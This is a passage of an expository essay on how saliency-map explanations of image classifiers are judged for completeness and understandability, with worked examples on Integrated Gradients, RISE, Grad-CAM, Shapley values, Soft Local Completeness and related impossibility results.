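# Completeness and understandability as criteria for judging saliency explanations of image classifiers

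## Saliency maps and the different meanings of the two criteria

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "goldfish", "sheep" or "tiger cat". Engineers train it on a large collection of labelled pictures rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the right category usually gets the highest score. The finished classifier may be very accurate, but nobody can tell from the parameters why it put a given picture in a given category. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the scale of the problem with ResNet, a popular design that has about 50 million learned parameters and performs some ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one image.

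A saliency map is an attempt to explain one decision by an image classifier in a form that a person can take in quickly. It is an array the size of the image that gives each pixel or region an importance score for one category. Software usually displays it as a coloured overlay, which is why many papers call it a heatmap. Many algorithms, known as attribution methods, produce these maps. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unifying VXAI* that different explanation algorithms can give conflicting results for the same model and input. Researchers therefore need a way to judge them.

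Saliency maps are often judged by their completeness and understandability. Completeness is, roughly, whether the map accounts for everything the classifier did. Understandability is whether a person can grasp the map and use it. The SVEA benchmark names both. Each term has several definitions, which differ enough that a map can be complete by one and incomplete by another.

### Class scores, post-hoc explanations and baselines

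In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a typical classifier on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet challenge, a public image recognition competition. For each image, the classifier returned 1,000 numbers, one per class. These class scores can take any value. A last step called softmax commonly turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The conversion matters for explanations because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the score for "cat" has fallen. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw scores for this reason when they computed images that would score highly for a class. Some later attribution methods explain the raw score, and others explain the probability.

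A map of this kind is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after training without changing the classifier. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, contrast this with ante-hoc approaches, in which the same model both predicts and explains, such as a simple linear formula whose weights can be read directly. Because a post-hoc method is separate from the classifier, it can introduce errors of its own, so a map may misdescribe the classifier. A map can also help explain a classifier's mistake. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, examined a photograph of several sheep in which a ResNet classifier had detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they guessed that black sheep had been scarce in the training pictures.

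Showing that a region mattered requires a comparison with an image that lacks the region's information. A classifier needs a value at every pixel, so attribution methods substitute a baseline, an input or pixel value that stands for missing information. Black pixels and blurred pixels are both common choices, but neither is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if an oval patch of a photograph is revealed on a plain canvas, the classifier may classify the oval as a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. In their own tests, they used a blurred canvas when adding pixels and constant values when removing them.

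### How the main methods produce a map

Gradient methods measure how fast the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues compute this rate for every pixel in a single backward pass, ignore its sign, and keep the largest value among the pixel's colour channels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages such rates over a series of images between the baseline and the actual image.

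*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network, at its last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero. The map therefore shows only evidence in favour of the class. It can be as coarse as 14 by 14 cells before software enlarges it to cover the photograph.

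Perturbation methods change the image and watch the output, so they need no access to the inside of the classifier. RISE covers the image with a large number of random masks, records the probability of the class for each masked version, and averages the masks with those probabilities as weights. Write *f* for the classifier's output, *I* for the image and *M* for a random mask; the score of pixel λ is then

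S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ],

the average output over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives the same reading.

A bright pixel in a gradient map means that the model's output is sensitive to a tiny change in that pixel. In a RISE map, it means that the output is high on average when the pixel is present. Neither value is obviously the share of the decision that the pixel is responsible for.

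### Why there is no correct map to compare with

For ordinary photographs, there is no right answer against which to grade the maps these methods produce. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, call ground truth for real-world data "fundamentally ill-defined", because the right map depends on what the trained network does, and nobody knows that in advance. In their example, if every X-ray with a tumour in a classifier's training set also has a small cross at the bottom, the classifier will learn to look for the cross. An accurate map will then highlight the cross, but a viewer who expects the tumour to be highlighted will call the map bad.

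Many image collections include boxes or outlines that people have drawn round the objects, but a correct saliency map may not match them. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier used the road as evidence of a car, a map that marks the road is right, but a comparison with the box round the car will penalise it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the general point that annotations record a target's location, which may differ from the location of the evidence the model uses. The paper still reports agreement with the annotations as a proxy, alongside masking tests, which hide or keep the highlighted pixels and record how the output changes.

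When a saliency map looks strange, a viewer cannot tell by eye whether the classifier uses strange evidence or the attribution method has failed. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the four combinations of a sound or flawed classifier with a sound or flawed explanation method. A viewer who judges by visual plausibility reaches the correct conclusion in only one of them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, also concludes that clinical plausibility is not a valid way to assess the quality of an explanation.

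One way around the problem is to build images for which the correct map seems clear. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted six kinds of geometric shape onto crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same mix of backgrounds for every class so that the background gave no clue. Their classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on test images, and they took the pixels of the shape as the correct map. This is about as good as a reference map gets, but it assumes that the classifier uses the whole shape. A classifier might tell squares from circles by a single corner, in which case a map that correctly marked only that corner would lose points for leaving out the rest of the square.

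Real photographs have no known correct saliency map to compare against, so researchers judge maps by properties that a good one ought to have. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, which covered one task and one type of network, the ranking of the attribution methods changed considerably with the evaluation protocol. The definitions of completeness and understandability therefore affect which method ranks highest.

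### What authors have meant by completeness

Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations on two scales, interpretability and completeness. The goal of completeness is to describe accurately how the system operates, and an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A full list of the network's operations and parameters is perfectly complete, because anyone with enough computing power could use it to work out the network's response to any image. But such a list is far too hard for people to understand, which is why they expect a trade-off between the two scales. This definition of completeness requires accuracy, since a false explanation would lead to wrong predictions and so could not count as very complete.

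Sokol and Flach distinguish truth to the classifier, which they class as soundness, from completeness, by which they mean how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that prompted it. They suggest measuring completeness by the share of cases in a data set that the explanation covers. One can also check whether the explanation remains correct for similar data points. This sense can be called generalisation completeness.

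The measure suits a rule such as "an applicant with three current loans gets no fourth", because one can count the applicants with three loans. It suits a saliency map much less well, because a map marks pixels in one photograph, and the same positions in the next photograph show something else. Someone first has to translate the marked pixels into a description such as "the dog's head", and the resulting share depends on the description they choose.

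In a review of 361 papers, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sort the evaluation of explanations under twelve properties. Correctness is "nothing but the truth" and completeness is "the whole truth". They then split completeness in two:

- Reasoning-completeness is the extent to which the explanation describes the internal workings of the model. The full list of parameters is again the extreme case.
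- Output-completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers the model's output, whatever goes on inside.

A simple stand-in model that always gave the same predictions as the classifier would be output-complete but have no reasoning-completeness. Saliency maps can hardly do well on reasoning-completeness either, because they show where evidence lies but not the steps that turn it into a score. Nauta and colleagues remark that researchers often assess reasoning-completeness only qualitatively, when they choose one type of explanation over another. Generalisation, which is central for Sokol and Flach, appears in the twelve-part scheme under a different property, continuity. Continuity mainly requires that similar inputs get similar explanations.

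Research on attribution methods also uses "completeness" in an arithmetical sense. A map has additive completeness when its scores sum to the classifier's output for the image minus its output for the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* establishes this property for Integrated Gradients, and other authors call it efficiency or conservation. It is the easiest version of completeness to check, since it only requires adding up the scores, but it doesn't specify where in the image those scores should fall.

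Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use completeness as their example of a property that the field has left underspecified. They cite two existing formalisations, the additive sense and the requirement that the concepts in an explanation suffice to recover the model's prediction. Under their own broader definition, an explanation is complete if it covers enough of the relevant behaviour, evidence or decision logic for its intended use, so one must decide what a map is for before calling it complete. In their hypothetical example, a map correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram, but it is incomplete for a radiologist who had already found the lesion and gets no help from the map with risk factors, diagnosis or the next step.

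Masking tests aim to measure a narrower property, coverage completeness, which means that the map marks all the evidence the decision rests on, or at least enough to reproduce the decision. These two standards differ when an image contains more evidence than the classifier needs.

Authors also disagree about how to classify completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues tabulate 30 earlier reviews, two of which divide fidelity into completeness and soundness, much as Sokol and Flach do. Nauta and colleagues instead list completeness as a separate property beside correctness. Dembinsky and colleagues' own scheme, proposed after reading 362 publications, includes coverage, which a method satisfies trivially as long as it produces an explanation. A claim that one method is "more complete" than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which meaning is intended.

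### What authors have meant by understandability

Dembinsky and colleagues complain that papers use interpretability, comprehensibility, understandability, transparency and explainability inconsistently. A reasonable starting point is Gilpin and colleagues' definition of interpretability, which requires a description simple enough for a person to understand, in a vocabulary that means something to that person. This makes interpretability depend on the reader's knowledge and biases, which seems right but is awkward to test, so most researchers test something easier.

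Simplicity is the easiest aspect of understandability to measure, because a number, generally called complexity, can be computed from a saliency map without asking people about it. Nauta and colleagues call simplicity compactness and justify it by the limits of human cognition, while Sokol and Flach speak of parsimony, filling the most gaps with the fewest arguments. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a version of complexity that adds up the values in the map to measure how much of the image it highlights. Lower is better, so, as they observe, a blank map gets the best possible score. Nobody learns anything from a blank map, so complexity can be at most one part of understandability. *SketchXplain* (2026) treats simplicity as one mark of an intuitive explanation, alongside coherence and quick interpretation, and objects that a saliency map can show users where to look without making clear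 why the region is relevant.

Other tests measure plausibility, which is how well a map agrees with what people would have marked. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box that an annotator drew round the object. The idea has some psychological basis. Sokol and Flach note that people more readily accept explanations that fit their beliefs, but add that a system can only be consistent with a user's prior knowledge if it has some model of that knowledge. The X-ray with the cross shows the problem with using plausibility to measure understanding. A map that marks the cross scores badly, even though it shows a doctor the most important fact about that classifier. Many people nonetheless compare explanations with expectations in practice. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% had compared explanations with expert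 knowledge and 11.8% had run a user study.

The most demanding sense is simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how much explanations help a person or another program predict a model's outputs. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), participants saw explanations from a bird classifier and chose a species. An answer counted as correct when it matched the classifier's prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. A participant could therefore identify the bird correctly and still fail by not foreseeing the classifier's mistake. Unlike the pointing game, this test separates knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the world.

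However, not every user study of "understandability" measures whether people can predict the classifier's output. *ConEx* (2026) reports an "understandability" study, one of a set of studies with 58 participants, in which people saw an image with one highlighted concept and picked the best match from five candidate explanations. They also judged whether each candidate was recognisable and described the recognisable ones in a word or two. Success in this study means that people can tell what the highlighted thing is.

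Simulatability also overlaps with completeness as Gilpin and colleagues define it, since both concern predicting a model's behaviour. But simulatability counts only what a reader manages to predict. A full list of parameters is complete because it makes every output predictable in principle, but a person reading it would predict almost nothing. So two papers could easily run much the same experiment, with one reporting the result as completeness and the other as understandability.

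### A worked example: head or tail

A very small classifier makes the disagreements concrete. Suppose it recognises a dog from either of two parts, the head or the tail. Let *h* be 1 if the head is visible and 0 if not, let *t* do the same for the tail, and let the output be

f = h + t − ht.

The output f is 0 when neither part is visible and 1 otherwise. The photograph to explain shows both parts, so f = 1, and the baseline image shows neither, so f = 0.

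The plain gradient for the head is 1 − t, which equals 0 when the tail is in view. By the same reasoning, the gradient for the tail is also 0. The gradient map is therefore blank, even though the classifier responds only to these two parts. The calculation is correct, because fading the head slightly would make no difference while the tail is there.

Integrated Gradients starts from the baseline and fades both parts in together, so that h = t = a while *a* rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for the head along the way is 1 − a, which averages 0.5. The tail also scores 0.5, so the scores sum to 1, the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline. RISE gives different scores. If the random masks hide each part half the time, independently, the output is always 1 when the head is visible, so the head scores 1, and so does the tail. A patch of grass has no influence on the output,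 so it scores the average output over all masks, which is 0.75 because at least one of the two parts is visible in three masks out of four.

One saliency map marks only a dog's head, while another marks both the head and the tail. In a hypothetical collection of 100 dog photographs, 60 show both parts, 25 show only the head and 15 show only the tail.

| Check | Head only | Head and tail |
|---|---|---|
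| Keep the marked parts, hide the rest | f stays 1: pass | f stays 1: pass |
| Remove the marked parts | f stays 1: fail | f falls to 0: pass |
| Number of parts marked (fewer is simpler) | 1 | 2 |
| Dog photographs that show a marked part | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Brightest point inside a box round the dog | hit | hit |

The two masking tests disagree because the head-only map marks enough evidence to reproduce the decision, but not all of the evidence. Additive completeness does not rule out this map, since scores of 1 for the head and 0 for the tail also sum to 1. (Integrated Gradients avoids these unequal scores because it scores inputs equally when they play interchangeable roles.) The head-only map is simpler, but a reader who assumes it marks all the evidence will expect the classifier to fail on a photograph that shows only the tail, when the output there is actually 1.

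The fuller map does not guarantee better predictions, though. The four possible photographs show neither part, only the head, only the tail, or both. A reader of the head-only map, who supposes that the head decides everything, predicts the classifier's answer correctly for three of the four. A reader who sees both parts marked may conclude that either one is enough and get all four right, or that the classifier needs both and get only two right. The map doesn't show which conclusion is correct. For a classifier that does need both parts, f = ht, Integrated Gradients also gives 0.5 to the head and 0.5 to the tail. The two classifiers therefore have identical maps for this photograph, each with scores that sum to 1, but they give opposite answers when only the tail is in view.

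## Completeness as scores that add up to the output

Additive completeness, the arithmetical sense of the word, comes down to one equation. Write *x* for the photograph, *b* for the baseline, *f* for the output that the map explains and Sᵢ for the score of pixel *i*. The requirement is

Σᵢ Sᵢ = f(x) − f(b).

Suppose a classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.92 for the photograph and 0.02 for a black image. The scores must then sum to 0.90, and a fin whose pixels sum to 0.09 accounts for a tenth of the total. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends this rule as a sanity check that matters most when people use the output as a quantity, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. In its chemistry example, pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of a network's prediction score, and all other pairs contributed −3%. The case for requiring exact sums is weaker for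 image classifiers, because people often use only the top label.

### Why Integrated Gradients adds up

The score that Integrated Gradients gives a pixel is its average gradient as the photograph fades in from the baseline, multiplied by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. To see why the scores add up, let g(α) = f(b + α(x − b)) be the output at stage α. By the chain rule,

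g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ.

Integrating from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(b), on the left and the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores on the right. The argument holds if the classifier is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, a condition the usual network components meet. Integrating the gradient along any smooth path from *b* to *x*, straight or not, gives the same total.

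### Conservation and efficiency

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, also produces pixel scores with a similar total. It passes the class score backwards through the network, and each unit divides what it receives among the units that feed it. In the basic scheme, the scores in every layer, including the pixels, therefore add up to the class score. This property is usually called conservation. The total is f(x) rather than f(x) − f(b), but the two are nearly equal when the baseline's score is close to zero, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends. That paper objects that the method can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs for every image, because the division of credit depends on how each network computes its output.

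Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For an image, the method starts from the baseline, puts in the real pixels one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. Once all the pixels are in, the changes add up to f(x) − f(b). A pixel's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders, so the Shapley values also add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called efficiency. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* describes efficiency as useful in practice because it keeps the scores on roughly the same scale as the model's output. Exact computation is infeasible for photographs, since even a 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels to put in order, so people use approximations such as the SHAP family of methods.

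Two explanations can have scores that add up to the same total but divide it differently among the inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of min(x₁, x₂), where both inputs are 0 in the baseline and the input to be explained has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value at every step between the baseline and the final input. The Shapley calculation changes the inputs one at a time and gives each one half, because the output rises only when the second input changes, and each input comes second in one of the two possible orders. Both answers are complete, and the paper describes preferring one as "somewhat subjective".

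Further axioms can narrow the choice. The 2017 paper claimed that a few of them single out methods that integrate along a path, and that a symmetry requirement then singles out the straight path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and it supplies repaired versions. One of these singles out Integrated Gradients by combining completeness with three other conditions: linearity (the map for a weighted sum of two classifiers is the weighted sum of their maps), the dummy axiom (a pixel that never affects the output scores zero), and symmetric monotonicity.

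### Measuring the residual

Software cannot usually evaluate the integral exactly. It computes the gradient at *m* evenly spaced images between the baseline and the photograph and averages the results, so the scores miss the required total by a residual:

R = | Σᵢ Sᵢ − (f(x) − f(b)) |.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* advises developers to check this figure and, if it is too large, to increase the number of steps, *m*. Between 20 and 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000 because its output was highly nonlinear.

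The error arises because the calculation treats the gradient as constant across each step, so the error shrinks as the steps get shorter. For the dog classifier from the worked example, f = h + t − ht, the gradient for the head at step *k* of *m* is 1 − k/m. These gradients average (m − 1)/(2m) instead of the exact 0.5. The tail gets the same score, so the two scores sum to 1 − 1/m, which is 0.90 for ten steps and 0.99 for a hundred.

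Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, measured the residual on small bird photographs with a ResNet-18 classifier. Their path starts from a noise image that a generative model derives from the photograph, but the residual is calculated the same way.

| Steps | Mean residual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.483 | 19.30% |
| 20 | 0.895 | 11.65% |
| 50 | 0.411 | 5.34% |
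| 100 | 0.229 | 2.98% |
| 200 | 0.101 | 1.34% |

From 50 steps on, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error, as in the dog example. A small residual is good evidence that the software integrated accurately, but no evidence that the baseline or the path was sensible. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the correct total "necessary but not sufficient".

### What a correct total leaves open

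Kavak and Wachinger (2026) point out in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that the baseline fixes the total that the scores must add up to, while changing the path between the same two images can only move credit from some pixels to others. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels no credit because the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is zero, so a black ski mask can get almost no score even if the classifier relies on it.

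In their tests on three image collections and two classifiers, replacing the black baseline with a single noise image raised the mean insertion score from 0.28 to 0.35, and averaging over 16 noise images raised it to 0.46. This score measures how quickly the class probability recovers as the highest-scoring pixels are restored. All three versions satisfy completeness for their own baselines, so checking it could not have shown which was best. Part of the gain may arise because the test fills hidden pixels with the mean colour of the training photographs, which is much closer to the centre of the noise than to black.

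The scores can also reflect irrelevant changes in the output along the path. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, call completeness "both the strength and the burden" of path methods because the scores must include every change on the way from the baseline. They built a function of two inputs with a single bump in its output and moved the bump around a circle, always far from the point to be explained. The Integrated Gradients scores at that point changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line between the baseline and the point. Their alternative replaces the single images on the path with random samples that gradually concentrate around the photograph. This weakened the effect but did not remove it. The scores then sum to the change in the average output over the samples, which differs slightly from the change in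 the output for the photograph itself.

The most damaging objection is that a worthless map can satisfy the axiom. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, imagine a flat map that gives every pixel the same score. If the output rises by 0.8 and the photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, giving each of the 50,176 pixels a score of about 0.000016 makes the total right. The map is perfectly complete and carries no information about where the evidence lies. The same trick works for any map whose scores do not sum to zero. Multiply every score by

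(f(x) − f(b)) / Σⱼ Sⱼ

and the new scores have the required total. One could take the map of a different photograph and make it complete in this way. The axiom is a single equation with 50,176 unknowns, so it is not surprising that it constrains so little.

Rescaling by a positive number also leaves the order of the pixels unchanged. Insertion and deletion scores depend only on that order, so they cannot show whether a map has additive completeness. Haddad and colleagues observe that several well-regarded methods, including Grad-CAM, lack the property and still do well in such tests. They conclude that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Zhang and colleagues call it necessary, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the total needs to be right for dividing a quantity but not for just finding the most important region.

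The axiomatic approach doesn't rely on completeness alone. It also includes the dummy axiom, which the flat map fails if the classifier ignores even one pixel. This is a fair defense of Integrated Gradients, whose scores follow from a definite calculation. But it doesn't make completeness a good way to grade a map of unknown origin, because checking the dummy axiom requires knowing which pixels the classifier ignores.

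Even a properly derived score may mislead a reader. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) reports that Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the class. Suppose one patch of an image shows an object plus glare, another shows only the glare, and the classifier subtracts the second from the first. The glare patch affects the output, so it receives a score, and the scores add up to the output, but a reader would be wrong to take that patch as a sign of the object.

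### Soft Local Completeness

Haddad and colleagues try to strengthen completeness by requiring the scores to add up correctly over many parts of the image as well as over the whole. Their method, Soft Local Completeness, blacks out random patches of the image and records the response to each masked version, defined as the class probability minus that class's probability for an all-black image. The scores of the visible pixels should sum to this response, and the difference between the sum and the response is the completeness gap.

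Their motivating example is a photograph of a great grey owl near the centre of the frame. The response is 0.8 for the full photograph and for three versions that each hide a different part of the surroundings. If the visible scores must sum to 0.8 in all four images, the scores in each hidden part must sum to zero. If no score can be negative, every hidden pixel must score exactly zero, and the central stripe around the owl, which is never hidden, must hold the whole 0.8. A flat map now fails, because hiding part of the image would lower the sum of its visible scores while the response stayed the same. The four equations do not determine how to divide the credit inside the stripe, so Haddad and colleagues spread it evenly.

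The example works because each region contains either all of the owl or none of it. Real classifiers rarely cooperate, and often no map can satisfy all the equations at once. The method therefore looks for the scores that make the gaps small on average. For a set *M* of masks, where x_m is the photograph under mask *m*, r(x_m) is the response to it and |m| is the number of visible pixels, the loss is

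L = (1 / 2|M|) Σₘ (1 / |m|) × [ r(x_m) − Σ Sᵢ over visible pixels ]².

Gradient descent lowers this loss by repeatedly adjusting the scores in the direction that reduces it fastest. The published experiments used 500 updates. The loss divides by |m| so that, if there were only one mask, a step of size one would close its gap completely by adding the same amount to every visible pixel. When only one pixel is visible, the whole response can be attributed to it, but when thousands are visible there is no reason to favour any of them. With many masks, a pixel's score settles where the adjustments from different masks balance. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, not access to its internals.

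The full version adds two penalties, one for differences between neighbouring pixels and one for the total size of the scores. These make the map smoother and sparser but are unrelated to completeness, so the maps are tidy partly because the designers preferred them that way.

Giving up an exact total lets the method distinguish the two dog classifiers. A simplified example has one pixel each for the head and tail, no penalties, and three masks that show the head, the tail and both. When either part is enough, the response is 1 for all three masks. Scores of 1 and 1 would fit the first two masks but sum to 2 for the third, so no map fits all three. The loss is lowest when each part scores 0.75. When the classifier needs both parts, the responses are 0, 0 and 1, and the loss is lowest when each part scores 0.25. Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases. The output for the full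 photograph is 1 in both cases, but the new scores sum to 1.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A sum above the output suggests duplicate evidence, and a sum below it suggests parts that work only together.

Haddad and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with several classifiers. These are some of the results for DenseNet201, a convolutional network. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. The deletion score measures how much of the class probability remains as the top pixels are removed.

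| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Local Completeness | 60.53 | 9.12 |
| Soft Local Completeness, best map by test score | 65.79 | 9.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 57.95 | 13.04 |
| RISE | 52.99 | 14.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.08 | 11.2 |

The gain over Integrated Gradients is large on insertion and modest on deletion. Grad-CAM, which lacks additive completeness, scores better than Integrated Gradients on insertion but worse on deletion, so the claim that a map can be good without this property depends somewhat on the test.

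These results probably overstate the new method's advantage, because it fits its scores to the classifier's responses to partly hidden photographs, which the insertion and deletion tests also measure. The variant in the second row goes further. It monitors the difference between insertion and deletion on the image it is explaining and keeps the best map. Kavak and Wachinger criticise a different method for steering its paths with a reward trained on its own test metric, and much the same criticism applies here. The plain version does not select its map this way, and it also came first on FunnyBirds, a benchmark with removable body parts. The overlap is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage, but the size of the real improvement is hard to judge.

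### A map that adds up cannot also describe local behaviour

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that completeness conflicts with another property people might want, which they call weak dependence on the input. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear. They divide the space of possible images into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A saliency method depends weakly on the input if it gives every image in a region the same map. This seems natural, since the classifier applies the same weights throughout the region. The plain gradient has this property.

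If the scores must add up to f(x) − f(b), a saliency map can stay the same throughout a region of images only where the output is constant. An unchanging map has the same sum for every image in the region, so f(x) − f(b) must also be the same for all of them.

The published proposition uses a looser definition of completeness, under which a map is complete if some fixed formula can recover the output, or its change from a baseline, from the map and the image. For an image with *D* pixels, each region has *D* weights and one constant, but a map holds only *D* numbers. Different weighted sums must therefore share a map, and no formula can recover the outputs of both throughout the region. This argument holds if the map varies continuously with the weights and the constant, an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret leave unstated. Under this looser definition, the conflict disappears for networks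 without constants, for purely linear models, and when the image and baseline lie in the same region, all of which Srinivas and Fleuret regard as corner cases.

They illustrate the problem with a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are greater than 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

| Point | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Output |
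|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The scores add up to the output at all three points. They make x₂ look more important at the first point and x₁ at the last, even though a small change in x₁ affects the output three times as much as the same change in x₂ at every point.

Whether this counts against Integrated Gradients depends on what the user wants to know. Its scores describe how the output rose from zero, and x₂ did have the larger weight on the early part of that path. Defenders of the method can reject weak dependence as a requirement, and the blank gradient map for the dog classifier is a good reason to do so. But the theorem rules out a map that satisfies both completeness and weak dependence, so a user has to know which of the two a given map satisfies.

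Srinivas and Fleuret's own way out is to record more than a map can hold. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values and blocks negative ones, they prove that

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ βₖ × ∂f/∂βₖ,

where the βₖ are the constants inside the network, known as biases. These full-gradients account for the output exactly and also satisfy weak dependence. The price is that some of the credit goes to parts of the network that have no place in the photograph. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the full-gradient account assigns the whole output to a bias and nothing to the input.

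The FullGrad method produces a picture by adding the bias terms from the convolutional layers to the input terms. The FullGrad paper acknowledges that the result is still an ordinary saliency map, with the same limitation as earlier ones. In that paper's ImageNet test, which removed the least important pixels, FullGrad did better than Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. In Haddad and colleagues' DenseNet201 comparison, it had the worst insertion and deletion scores of all the methods.

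### When complete scores are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, one cannot safely infer from a positive score that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a zero score that the feature makes no difference. Many people read scores this way. A method is linear in this sense if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

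Two imaginary classifiers both respond to the brightness of one pixel, which is 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in the black baseline. The first classifier's output rises from 0 to 0.4 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.7, then to 0.6 at 0.9. The second classifier's output rises from 0 to 0.6 at 0.7, then falls to 0.4 at 0.9. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the photograph, so a complete and linear method must give the pixel a score of 0.5 in both cases, even though brightening the pixel slightly would raise the first output and lower the second. Soft Local Completeness does not distinguish the two classifiers either, because its masks show the pixel only at 0.8 or at 0.

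The theorem generalises this trick. A user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the classifier as one feature varies within a small interval around its present value, and sees only the attribution scores. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of correctly accepting the first. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

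specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off. The proof keeps the chosen behaviour inside the interval and changes the function outside it so that the score takes any desired value.

This result assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the interval, which is usually true of black pixels. It also assumes that the set of possible classifiers includes the bent functions, which networks of reasonable size can represent. The result does not hold for linear models, where most attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly. It also does not cover every method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can be used to answer the question perfectly when the interval is small enough, because it ignores the baseline.

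The guarantee concerns the worst case, and training may seldom produce such awkward functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x. With *a* drawn from a normal distribution and certain baselines, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of three small-image collections and tested how well saliency scores predict whether raising or lowering a single pixel would increase the output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, but so did the plain gradient and the other local methods, which are not complete. The image experiments therefore give little reason to blame completeness in particular. They also concern single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions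 of a saliency map.

Another reply is that Integrated Gradients explains the difference from a baseline and was never meant to predict small changes. That is correct, but completeness guarantees only what the scores add up to, so a part's score may not match the effect of removing it. In the dog classifier that needs only one part, the head scores 0.5, but removing the head alone does not change the output.

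Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the classifier directly. For instance, one can vary a watermark on an X-ray and see whether the output changes. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, enough random trials will detect a real effect with probability as close to 1 as desired. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 evaluations detect an effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could test every combination of pixels in a photograph. Changing whole regions at once requires far fewer evaluations.

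## Completeness tested by keeping or removing the highlighted pixels

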